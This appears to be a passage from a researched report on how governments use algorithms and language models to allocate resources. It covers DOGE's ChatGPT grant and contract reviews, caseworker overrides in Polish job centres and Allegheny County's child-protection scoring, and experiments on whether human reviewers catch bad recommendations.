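Fox's question works as a very crude objective function. It scores each project on its connection to DEI, and the words "at all" put the cut-off just above zero. The question leaves out scholarly merit, public benefit and the work already done, so they have a weight of zero. Fox made those choices by writing the question, but he left ChatGPT to decide what counted as DEI and how faint a connection was enough.

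The VA prompt had more parts, so it left more judgement to the model. Many useful contracts don't provide direct patient care, and the prompt didn't specify how to weigh their usefulness against that. The model called one contract "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but still flagged it as a soft service. A hospital administrator might have reached the opposite decision from the same facts. Nobody can look up the weight that decided the case, because the prompt doesn't contain one and the model may not have used anything like a fixed weight.

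An agency can still estimate how a prompt behaves. It could take one contract, change one fact at a time and record when the answer changes, much as analysts inferred the unwritten weights in the old American lung rules. Dickerson and colleagues do this with pairs of kidney patients. DOGE could have tried Fox's question on a few dozen grants that specialists had already classified, and the grant on flap books would probably have shown that "at all" was too broad.

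Such an estimate holds only for the model and wording the agency tested. In Hosseini and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning always chose at random for kidneys and for lung cancer treatment, but gave a hip replacement to the non-smoker in 85% of trials. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose patient A in 33% of kidney trials without extended reasoning and in 2% with it. An engineer might turn on extended reasoning to improve accuracy and accidentally change the allocation. By contrast, when the American transplant board wanted to give nearness more weight in allocating lungs, it had to vote and publish the new figure.

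The values still come from people. Someone chooses the model, writes the prompt and decides what to do with the answers, as McMahon found DOGE had done. Whether a model could hold values itself doesn't change who has to explain the result. But the person who writes the prompt may have no right to set the objective. Congress had given the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chair, advised by a council of 26 private citizens. Fox set the criterion in practice without that authority, and the chair didn't know how Fox had applied it.

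### Consistency and reasons

Language models can apply the same question to thousands of cases without getting tired or doing favours for people they know, which gives them an advantage over officials. In the first kidney test, people went against the majority choice 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Part of that gap exists because the human figure combines answers from many people, while each model's figure comes from one model answering repeatedly. But individuals are inconsistent too, as Boerstler and colleagues found when they repeated their questions, so two applicants with identical files might reasonably prefer to be judged by the model.

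They would prefer the model less if it were consistently wrong. The VA program put the same false value, $34 million, on about 1,100 contracts, whereas a careless official would have made scattered mistakes. Repeated errors are at least easy to notice if someone checks, and a column of identical values should have made any reviewer suspicious.

The realistic alternative to a model may also be something worse than careful human review. Lavingia said nobody could go through 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days, and he doubted it was possible even with software. Before Fox used ChatGPT, he had searched the humanities grants for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot" and sorted grants into lists he called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". A model that reads whole descriptions could be fairer than a word search if someone gives it a sensible question.

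A model can also give reasons in every case, which few officials have time to do. These reasons helped people challenge decisions in both reviews. ProPublica could show what was wrong with the decision on internet service because the program had recorded a justification for it, and McDonald objected to some cancellations because he could read the explanations. Lavingia published his code with Musk's approval, and contractors wrote to ask him why they were at risk. A panel that cancelled contracts in private would have left much less to examine.

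However, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. Fox required ChatGPT to begin with yes or no. Language models write their text in order, so unless the model reasoned before it began its reply, the explanation came after the verdict and could only justify it. Extended reasoning puts the steps before the verdict. When Hosseini and colleagues read the reasoning of models that held B highly responsible but still chose at random, most of it acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. That fits the models' choice, but it is still generated text and could leave out whatever determined the decision. Changing the facts is a better test. If a model's stated reason for flagging a contract is that staff could do the work in-house, a reviewer can add a sentence saying that they can't and run the prompt again. If the model still flags the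 contract, the stated reason was not the deciding one.

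## Caseworkers in Poland and Pennsylvania: two records of human override

The acting chairman of the humanities endowment could object to a grant cancellation but not stop it. Officials in Polish job centres and at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania had more power, because they could reject the computer's result in an individual case. The Polish clerks hardly ever did so, while the Pennsylvania staff did it often enough for researchers to study which results they rejected.

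### Three profiles for the unemployed

In May 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, or profiles, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. A person's profile determined what help the local job centre could offer, such as training, an apprenticeship or a job placement. A clerk interviewed the person at a computer, and GISWatch, a review of digital rights around the world, reports that each answer entered earned between 0 and 8 points. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, allowed 22 answers, and someone had to decide how many points each one deserved.

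Based on the total, 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. The ministry had the authority to set the objective, but the people who built the software made some of the choices. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace "backstage decision-making" during the software's development and discrepancies between the law and the algorithm.

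Clerks could accept or refuse the profile the computer assigned, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The ministry had first intended the profile as advice, but it also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions, which overrides would undermine. Most clerks lacked the time to consider each decision in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned an override, which they could defend only with their own judgement. If they accepted a bad profile, they could blame the computer.

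Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that job seekers could not question or appeal against a profile, and that anyone who refused profiling lost their status as unemployed. The clerk's power therefore mattered more, because job seekers had no other formal way to get a wrong profile corrected. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, conclude that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes altogether.

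The government eventually decided to scrap the system, and job centres stopped using it in 2019. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, had argued that the system's criteria were discriminatory and opaque. GISWatch describes the episode as a successful human rights intervention.

### A score for calls about children

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives thousands of calls a year from people who suspect that a child is being neglected or abused. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, including bodily injury and sexual abuse. For most of the others, staff decide whether to send an investigator. The county has limited staff to investigate calls, so this is also an allocation system, though many families would rather not be investigated.

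In August 2016 Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to score each call from 1 to 20. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the first version used two models. One predicted whether officials would remove the child from home, and the other whether someone would report the child again. Each score covered a twentieth of the children in the data used to build the tool. Staff saw only the highest score that any child in the family received from either model.

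If any child scored 18 or more on the removal model, the software marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. For all other calls the score was only advice.

The design contains several value choices. Removal and repeat reports are proxies for harm to a child, and both depend partly on what neighbours, teachers and officials choose to do. Using the highest score in a family makes larger families more likely to be flagged. If each child had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, and siblings' scores were independent, a family with four children would have a 48% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.85⁴). Siblings share much of their record, so the real effect must be smaller. It could still add to racial differences, since calls about Black children in the county tend to involve more children.

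The county did more than the Polish ministry to open these choices to criticism. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), it had outside researchers analyse the ethics of the tool before launch and evaluate its effects afterwards. It also gave independent researchers its data, including some from a period when the tool malfunctioned.

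### When the scores were wrong

For more than a year after the launch, some of the scores were wrong because the software's searches for family information in the county's databases sometimes wrongly returned zero. A parent with a long record could therefore appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with what staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. Some differences had more ordinary causes, such as officials later identifying a different person as the suspected abuser.

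Staff had taken the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, but their choice of calls changed. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the calls that the corrected model would have marked as mandatory, up from 58% before.

They also noticed many of the errors. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They were about as likely to investigate a call that should have carried the mandatory mark whether its displayed score was high or low, even if the error exceeded 12 points. Among the families they visited in the 11 to 15 range, investigators then opened a case for more than half of those who were underscored, compared with 15% of the others. So these overrides mostly led investigators to families they thought needed help.

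Errors in the other direction were harder to catch. Staff overrode the software on 34% of all calls marked for mandatory investigation and on 43% of those marked by mistake. The difference is real but not large, and 57% of the calls marked by mistake were still investigated. Some of those calls probably deserved an investigation because of what the caller had said. But below the highest scores, staff responded much the same way to an inflated score as to a correct one.

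De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff did as well as they did. Staff could still see the missing history in the original records, and they had learned to read those records before the score existed. If the second reason matters, people hired after 2016 might do worse. However, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated better for the errors. Access to the records therefore looks like the stronger explanation, although the data contained few people who had never worked without the score.

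### The racial gap with and without workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county had let the score decide. They imagined a rule that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. On 27 April 2022 the county sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis*, issued corrected figures two days later. These are the corrected shares of children investigated:

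| | Black children (%) | White children (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, 15 or more | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |
| Mandatory marks alone | 32.5 | 20.8 | 11.7 |
| Workers with the score | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |

Workers using the score produced a gap less than half as large as the score alone would have produced. But the county never proposed to let the score decide, and the gap was almost the same before workers had a score.

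Another weakness of the comparison is that the rule would investigate more children than the workers did. Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers made, but on the corrected data the rule would investigate about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%. The second row of the table partly addresses this problem by showing that a much stricter rule, which investigated only the mandatory cases, would still leave a wider gap than the workers did.

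A narrower gap also doesn't prove good judgement, because careless decisions can narrow it too. Suppose the county had followed the cut-off for 40% of children and decided the rest by a lottery that ignored race. The gap would have been 0.4 × 17.9, or about 7.2 points, almost exactly the workers' figure. To tell judgement from chance, researchers need to know whether the workers' decisions were better, and the data don't settle this. In the first analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. The corrected analysis reversed the order, with 48.4% for the score and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew their earlier conclusion about accuracy. They also doubt the test itself, because it judges workers on the outcomes the tool predicts, while workers are trying to find out whether a child is safe.

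In July 2021 the researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Many complained that the score ignored the allegation itself and relied too heavily on a family's past dealings with public services. In one case the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to the family of a boy who had many earlier reports and had used public mental health services more than fifty times. The caseworker wanted to close the call, reasoning that an investigation would achieve nothing because the boy was already in custody. In another case, a white teenager needed nine root canals after five years without dental care, and the dentist had never reported it. The caseworker thought the dentist had said nothing because the boy was white.

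Black families in the county have more contact with public services, so workers who discount records of that contact would narrow the racial gap even if they never thought about race. One supervisor called the narrowing "not the intention, just the outcome". The workers may have been wrong about some of the details, since the county says that receiving benefits lowered the score for 45% of families.

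A newer study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compared 79,725 calls from before and after the launch and found that the tool improved on the workers' decisions. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. The largest effect, 6 points, was among calls with scores of 18 to 20, most of which the software marks for investigation unless a supervisor objects. The racial gap in removals from home also fell, by 1.7 points.

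Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compare workers using the score with the score alone, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers before and after they had the score. Workers seem to have rejected many of the score's high ratings for Black children, while the mandatory mark led them to investigate high-risk white families they would not have investigated before. Missed cases, in which officials removed a child from home within six months of declining to investigate, became 22% less common for white families and 11% less common for Black families.

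Rittenhouse and colleagues' study has the stronger design for judging what the tool changed, but the county introduced the tool everywhere at once, so another change in 2016 could explain part of the result. The overall gap fell sharply that year and then widened again, although the reduction among the highest scores lasted. Two of the three researchers also helped develop the tool, so a replication by an independent team would be useful.

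The county has revised the model several times. In late 2018 it stopped using public benefits as a predictor and added birth records. A third version followed in July 2019 and was still the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues published in July 2026.

### What made overriding easier

The Polish override rate covers all profiles, while Pennsylvania's rate of 34% covers only the calls marked for investigation. The gap between the rates is too large to come only from this difference in counting, and the two records suggest several other explanations.

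| | Polish job centres | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|
| What the software produced | A profile that fixed the help on offer | A score, with a default for the highest |
| What else staff knew | The person in the interview | The call, the original records, colleagues' views |
| Cost of departing from it | Time, and fear of supervisors | None for most calls; a supervisor's approval for the highest scores |
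| Who else could object | Nobody, for a single profile | A supervisor reviewed each call |

Outside information explains part of the difference. Polish clerks had some too, since they met the people they profiled, but they had little time to use it. Training probably explains less. Poland's job centres also predated the profiles, so many clerks must have known how to work without them.

The personal risk of overriding seems more important. In Pennsylvania, a caseworker who doubted a score could raise it with a supervisor, who had to read the file anyway. Colleagues also discussed difficult calls across the partitions between their desks. In Poland, clerks feared their supervisors. Both agencies held staff accountable, but the Polish clerks expected to answer mainly for the changes they made.

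An agency can also make overriding easier in one direction than in the other. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny staff need a supervisor's approval to leave a high-scoring family alone, but need no approval to investigate a family the software recommends leaving alone. The rule implies that a missed case is worse than an unnecessary investigation. That may well be right, but it is a value judgement that influences the outcome as much as a weight in the formula would.

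Software can also help when it sets no default decision. *Better Together?* (2025) describes an experiment in another child-protection agency, which gave workers access to a risk score for a randomly chosen set of calls. Workers could ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions. Children whose workers had access went to hospital with injuries 29% less often, even though the agency did not investigate more families. Access also narrowed the racial gap among low-scoring children. Only about 4% of the children involved with that agency were Black, so this last result may not carry over to a county like Allegheny, where Black children are involved in half of all calls.

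### Saving overrides for later

Caseworkers may also hold back from overriding because they cannot do so every time they disagree. A manager may tolerate only a few exceptions a month, or a better programme may have only a few places. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how a sensible caseworker would ration a fixed number of overrides.

Their example is homelessness services. In each period two households arrive and one place is available. The official rule gives it to the household that is worse off, but sometimes the other household would gain more from it. The caseworker can then override the rule, up to K times over T periods. The gain from an override is the difference between what the two households would get out of the place, or zero if the official choice is already the better one. The best policy is to override only when

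gain today ≥ V(periods left after today, k) − V(periods left after today, k − 1)

where k is the number of overrides left and V is the total welfare the caseworker can expect from then on. The right-hand side is what one saved override is worth.

Suppose a caseworker can override once in two weeks. Each week, there is a 50% chance that overriding gains nothing, a 25% chance that it gains 2 extra months of stable housing, and a 25% chance that it gains 10. Saving the override for the second week gains an average of 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3 months. The caseworker should therefore pass up a gain of 2 months in the first week but take a gain of 10, and so will override in the first week 25% of the time. If the possible gains are instead 5 and 7 months, the average is still 3, but both gains exceed it, so the caseworker will override in the first week 50% of the time.

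Counting the gains in days instead of months would multiply every gain by about 30 and change neither percentage. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, the rate at which an ideal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and on the time and overrides left, but not on the overall size of the gains. A good caseworker waits if a few cases offer much larger gains than the rest, but has little reason to wait if the gains are all similar.

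The model assumes that the caseworker knows the gain exactly and that raising total welfare is the right aim. The official rule puts the greatest need first, so by that standard a caseworker who overrides it to raise total welfare is replacing the objective setter's values, however skilfully they ration the overrides.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers assigned households to an emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing without advice from an algorithm. The researchers trained a simple decision tree on 34 facts about each household to recover the caseworkers' usual practice, and counted departures from that practice as overrides. The results therefore show how caseworkers depart from their usual practice, which may differ from how people depart from an algorithm's recommendation.

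Caseworkers responded to available space. The odds that a caseworker would downgrade a household from transitional housing to a shelter fell by 19% with a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of people who had left transitional housing in the past week. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and lower in several months after October, when the federal budget year begins. This pattern would fit caseworkers who used resources early because they saw little reason to wait. But weekend arrivals could also make Monday's cases harder, and Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations.

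Clerks in Poland may also have made few changes partly because they rationed them. A clerk who believed that supervisors would tolerate only one or two changes a month would sensibly save them for the worst mistakes and let the ordinary ones through. The low rate would then reflect what clerks thought supervisors would accept more than the quality of the profiles.

### What an override rate can show

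The share of recommendations that a reviewer overrides depends on three things:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer overrides, and f is the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides by mistake. One number cannot reveal all three. Each of these invented offices handles 1,000 cases and overrides 10 of them:

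| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, alert reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, passive reviewer | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| Good software, confused reviewer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

All three offices would report an override rate of 1%, close to the Polish figure, so the Polish rate alone doesn't prove that the clerks were rubber-stamping. What the clerks said about time and fear is better evidence, because those pressures would have discouraged overrides whether the profiles were right or wrong. The profiles themselves were hard to check. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska note in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that because access to such algorithms is restricted, it is often unknown whether their designers applied the statistics correctly.

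A high override rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the software is poor or that staff dislike it. The rate also depends on how researchers count overrides. For roughly the same period in Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff overrode 34% of mandatory marks, while Cheng and colleagues found 21%. The two groups used different exclusions, and the second counted children instead of calls and used recalculated scores. Some overrides may never be counted. A Polish clerk who wanted a different profile could in principle have picked a different one of the 22 answers, and the record would have shown that the clerk agreed with the computer.

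The faulty scores in Pennsylvania were more informative because they let researchers compare how often staff overrode mistaken and correct marks. Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory marks and fewer than 34% of the correct ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. A reviewer who overrode both kinds equally often would add only noise, whatever the overall rate. This test is limited because "mistaken" here means different from what the model should have produced, and a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child.

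To check whether caseworkers catch the software's errors, an agency could draw a random sample of closed files each month and have a second caseworker decide them without seeing the score or the first decision. It shouldn't wait for a software fault to find out, and it can't ethically plant false scores in real child-protection cases the way researchers can in laboratory experiments. If the second caseworker disagrees with the software but the first one followed it, the first may have let an error through. The sample has to include accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because an override log doesn't include errors that reviewers approved.

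## Experiments on whether reviewers catch bad recommendations

Allegheny staff could check a family's original records, which probably helped them notice faulty scores. Many laws and policies assume that any official who sees a computer's recommendation can also spot errors in it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that most people can't, and that governments do harm by assuming they can.

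### What the policies expect of people

Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world on the role of people when governments use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and ten of these concern American tools for criminal justice and child welfare, including Allegheny County's. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input.

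An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve", and most high-stakes tools already leave the final step to a person. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it. None of the seven policies on meaningful input defines the term precisely, though they suggest that reviewers should understand the software, consider all the relevant information and be free to disagree. Green replies that officials in most high-stakes settings already have that freedom, and cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

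Automation bias can produce two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the software gave no warning, as when a surgeon doesn't check patient B for infection because the system hasn't flagged one. In a commission error, the person follows bad advice despite evidence against it, as when the surgeon has seen B's positive test and still accepts the match. Training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses.

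People also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Police in London thought facial recognition matches were right three times as often as they were, while American judges have often overruled sound advice to release defendants. Green therefore claims that people are bad at judging when to follow a recommendation, whether they trust algorithms too much or too little. The job is also hard in itself. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

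### Who takes the blame

Green also criticizes these policies for making flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. If the court doubted the score's accuracy, Green argues, it should have examined the score more closely instead of relying on judges to correct it.

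Human review also lets an agency claim credit for the software without taking responsibility for it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics raised concerns, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review.

Green draws here on M. C. Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure and so protect the people who built it or chose to use it. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The investigators could have done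 better, but the chief's department had chosen to give them a system that he himself had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Reviewers can also blame the software. Albright, an economist, studied a natural experiment in which American bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Advice to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges who follow the advice expect less blame if a released defendant commits a crime, much as Polish clerks could blame the computer for a bad profile. An agency might therefore blame its reviewer for an error while the reviewer blames the software, and neither would give the person affected an explanation.

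### Catching wrong recommendations

Agencies may want reviewers to catch factual errors, to correct decisions that put one group at a disadvantage, or to show mercy and consider circumstances that the software can't. Most experiments test only whether reviewers catch factual errors.

A reviewer can remove errors and also introduce them. The formula for the override rate contains both: e × c is the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects a wrong recommendation, and (1 − e) × f is the share in which the reviewer spoils a right one. If each case has only two possible decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if

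e × c > (1 − e) × f

If the software is wrong in 25% of cases, a reviewer who catches half of its errors does more good than harm only if they overturn fewer than one in six of its correct recommendations. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, the limit is about one in 38. As the software improves, reviewers who catch the same share of errors must therefore overturn a much smaller share of correct recommendations to do more good than harm.

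The largest body of evidence fits this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

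They report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If people's scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, a g of 0.5 means a gap of about 5 points.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
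| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |

So the combination usually beat people working alone but did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The last two rows are the most useful for judging human review. Adding a person usually made results worse where the AI was more accurate, and better where the person was more accurate.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, so the people added four more mistakes per hundred cases than they removed. When the task was to identify birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%, so the people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per hundred cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at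 a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Green's general claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too broad, though these results support it where the algorithm is clearly better. They also support the doubts about explanations. On average, showing an explanation of the AI's answer or its level of confidence made no significant difference, though designers often add these features to help reviewers.

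The average does not reliably predict the result in any particular office. Results varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and the tasks were ones researchers found convenient to study. All the experiments predate the second half of 2023. If newer models outperform people on more tasks and the same pattern holds, human review would cause more losses, but only experiments with those models can test this.

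### Judges who do better than the score

American bail judges decide whether defendants go free before trial, and often see a recommendation based on a risk score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examined real decisions by judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who often departed from these recommendations. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime, so the researchers had a clear standard for evaluating each decision.

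A strict judge can reduce such misconduct by detaining more people. To measure skill instead of strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again, a rate of 20%. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the algorithm's rate would be 17.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points lower than the judge's.

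The judge detained some of the algorithm's 80, so nobody can observe what those people would have done if free. To estimate the missing results, the researchers relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges released many people of the kind that strict judges detained, and their cases helped with the estimate.

In a 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues, judges' overrides of an algorithm's recommendations raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The algorithm outperformed 90% of the judges, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

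The successful judges resembled the others in political affiliation and years of experience, and they were spread evenly from strict to lenient, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court could not have identified them from override rates alone.

The difference seems to come from how the judges used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more successful judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug or alcohol problems and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk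 defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct rates.

This is the best evidence against a single rule for all reviewers. Most judges made matters worse when they were free to override the algorithm, but automating every decision would lose the contribution of the most skilled judges. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out. They don't show that such training would work, and few agencies have enough randomly assigned cases to identify their best reviewers. The results also come from one city and count only misconduct, not the jobs or homes that defendants may lose when they are detained.

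### Correcting unfair patterns

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would prevent discrimination by software. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who acted as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan that was then tripled, and chose how much to give back.

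The researchers then trained software to predict who would add well and who would return the most money. A "generic" version used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality, but this is a fairly weak guarantee of fairness because income can differ between men and women.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two of these applicants. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third decided alone, a third saw grades from the fair software and a third saw grades from the generic version. The researchers told this last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

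The professionals given the generic software relied on it anyway, just as much as the others relied on the fair version. Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. Those using the fair software still favoured Germans but showed no preference for women. Those using the generic software, which strongly favoured men and also favoured Germans, discriminated against women and Italians.

They did not always follow the software, however. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either version of the software in every case. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Light reliance still changed the pattern of decisions, because the generic software consistently pushed decisions in the same direction while people's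 reasons for ignoring it varied.

A reviewer can thus pass on a system's bias without trusting the system much. The participants' own preferences affected their choices equally whichever version they saw, so they added their own biases to the software's. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reasonably concluded from this experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem in one respect, because it paid people for picking strong performers and not for fairness, whereas real employers also have legal duties. But employers have commercial aims too, and professionals in follow-up interviews and workshops said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override recommendations.

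Unfair patterns rarely show in a single file, so an auditor is better placed than a case reviewer to find them. Reviewers' discretion can also create them. Green cites several studies in which American judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Allegheny caseworkers reduced racial disparities, though not on purpose.

### Mercy and context

We can learn much less about mercy from experiments, because they score decisions against a known right answer, and merciful decisions often don't have one. A judge might have a good moral reason to release a low-risk father so that he can keep his job, but the bail study would measure only whether the father appeared in court and stayed out of trouble.

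The claim that reviewers add context is easier to support with evidence. The most successful bail judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and Allegheny staff had the allegation itself. In a case study of lending, HIIG argues that human judgement is indispensable when an application is ambiguous. Many professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also believed they could assess an applicant's particular situation better than software. However, they said they got no feedback on whether their decisions turned out well, so they had little way to check this belief.

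A recommendation can also weaken the judgement that reviewers are there to supply. Green describes simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, and less to other considerations, when they saw a risk score. They may not have noticed the change. A reviewer asked to balance risk against a defendant's family duties could end up thinking mainly about risk because it has a number attached.

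Green responds that if an algorithm omits an important consideration, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. That works for considerations officials can anticipate. For example, if every hospital has patients who miss appointments because they care for a relative, the transplant network can write a rule for them. But no one can list every reason for an exception in advance, so an agency that wants to allow unforeseen exceptions has to give someone the power to make them. Experiments like these can't settle whether to grant that power, because the case for it depends more on what the agency owes the people it decides about than on measured gains in accuracy.

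### A reviewer with other values

An official who makes exceptions also changes the results intended by the politician or manager who chose the algorithm. Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that this objective setter has no control over the outcome if caseworkers can change any recommendation. If caseworkers can change only a limited share, the objective setter can still pick the wrong algorithm by ignoring the changes they will make.

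Suppose algorithm X would score 100 on the official's objective if caseworkers always followed it, but could fall to 60 if they changed as many decisions as the rules allowed. Algorithm Y would score 90 and could fall no lower than 80. An official who overlooks the changes caseworkers might make will choose X, while one who plans for the worst will choose Y. Planning for the worst is probably too pessimistic for most offices, since few caseworkers set out to defeat a policy, but it protects an official who can't predict what they will do.

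The researchers illustrated the problem with a standard set of 506 records about housing around Boston, using programs in place of people. One program predicted whether homes in each area were worth more or less than the median, under an objective that discouraged predictions linked to the share of Black residents (weight 0.5) or to property tax (0.25). Another acted as a reviewer with different weights.

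A wide range of other weights led to decisions that differed from the official's in at most 1% of cases, or about five of the 506. A reviewer could therefore make the decisions match quite different values by changing only those five. A less worrying interpretation is that the choice of weights matters little in this dataset, and so does the reviewer's interference, because very different weights produce almost the same decisions.

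To simulate a reviewer who meant no harm, the researchers replaced a growing number of recommendations with the true answers from the data, as an expert might when correcting errors. The result was more troubling, because the decisions became more closely linked to race and tax, a link the historical data already contained. Catching errors can therefore conflict with correcting unfair patterns. For example, an employment service might deliberately offer more training to women returning to work after years of caring for children. A caseworker who accurately predicts that one of them will struggle to find a job could undo this by moving her to a cheaper programme.

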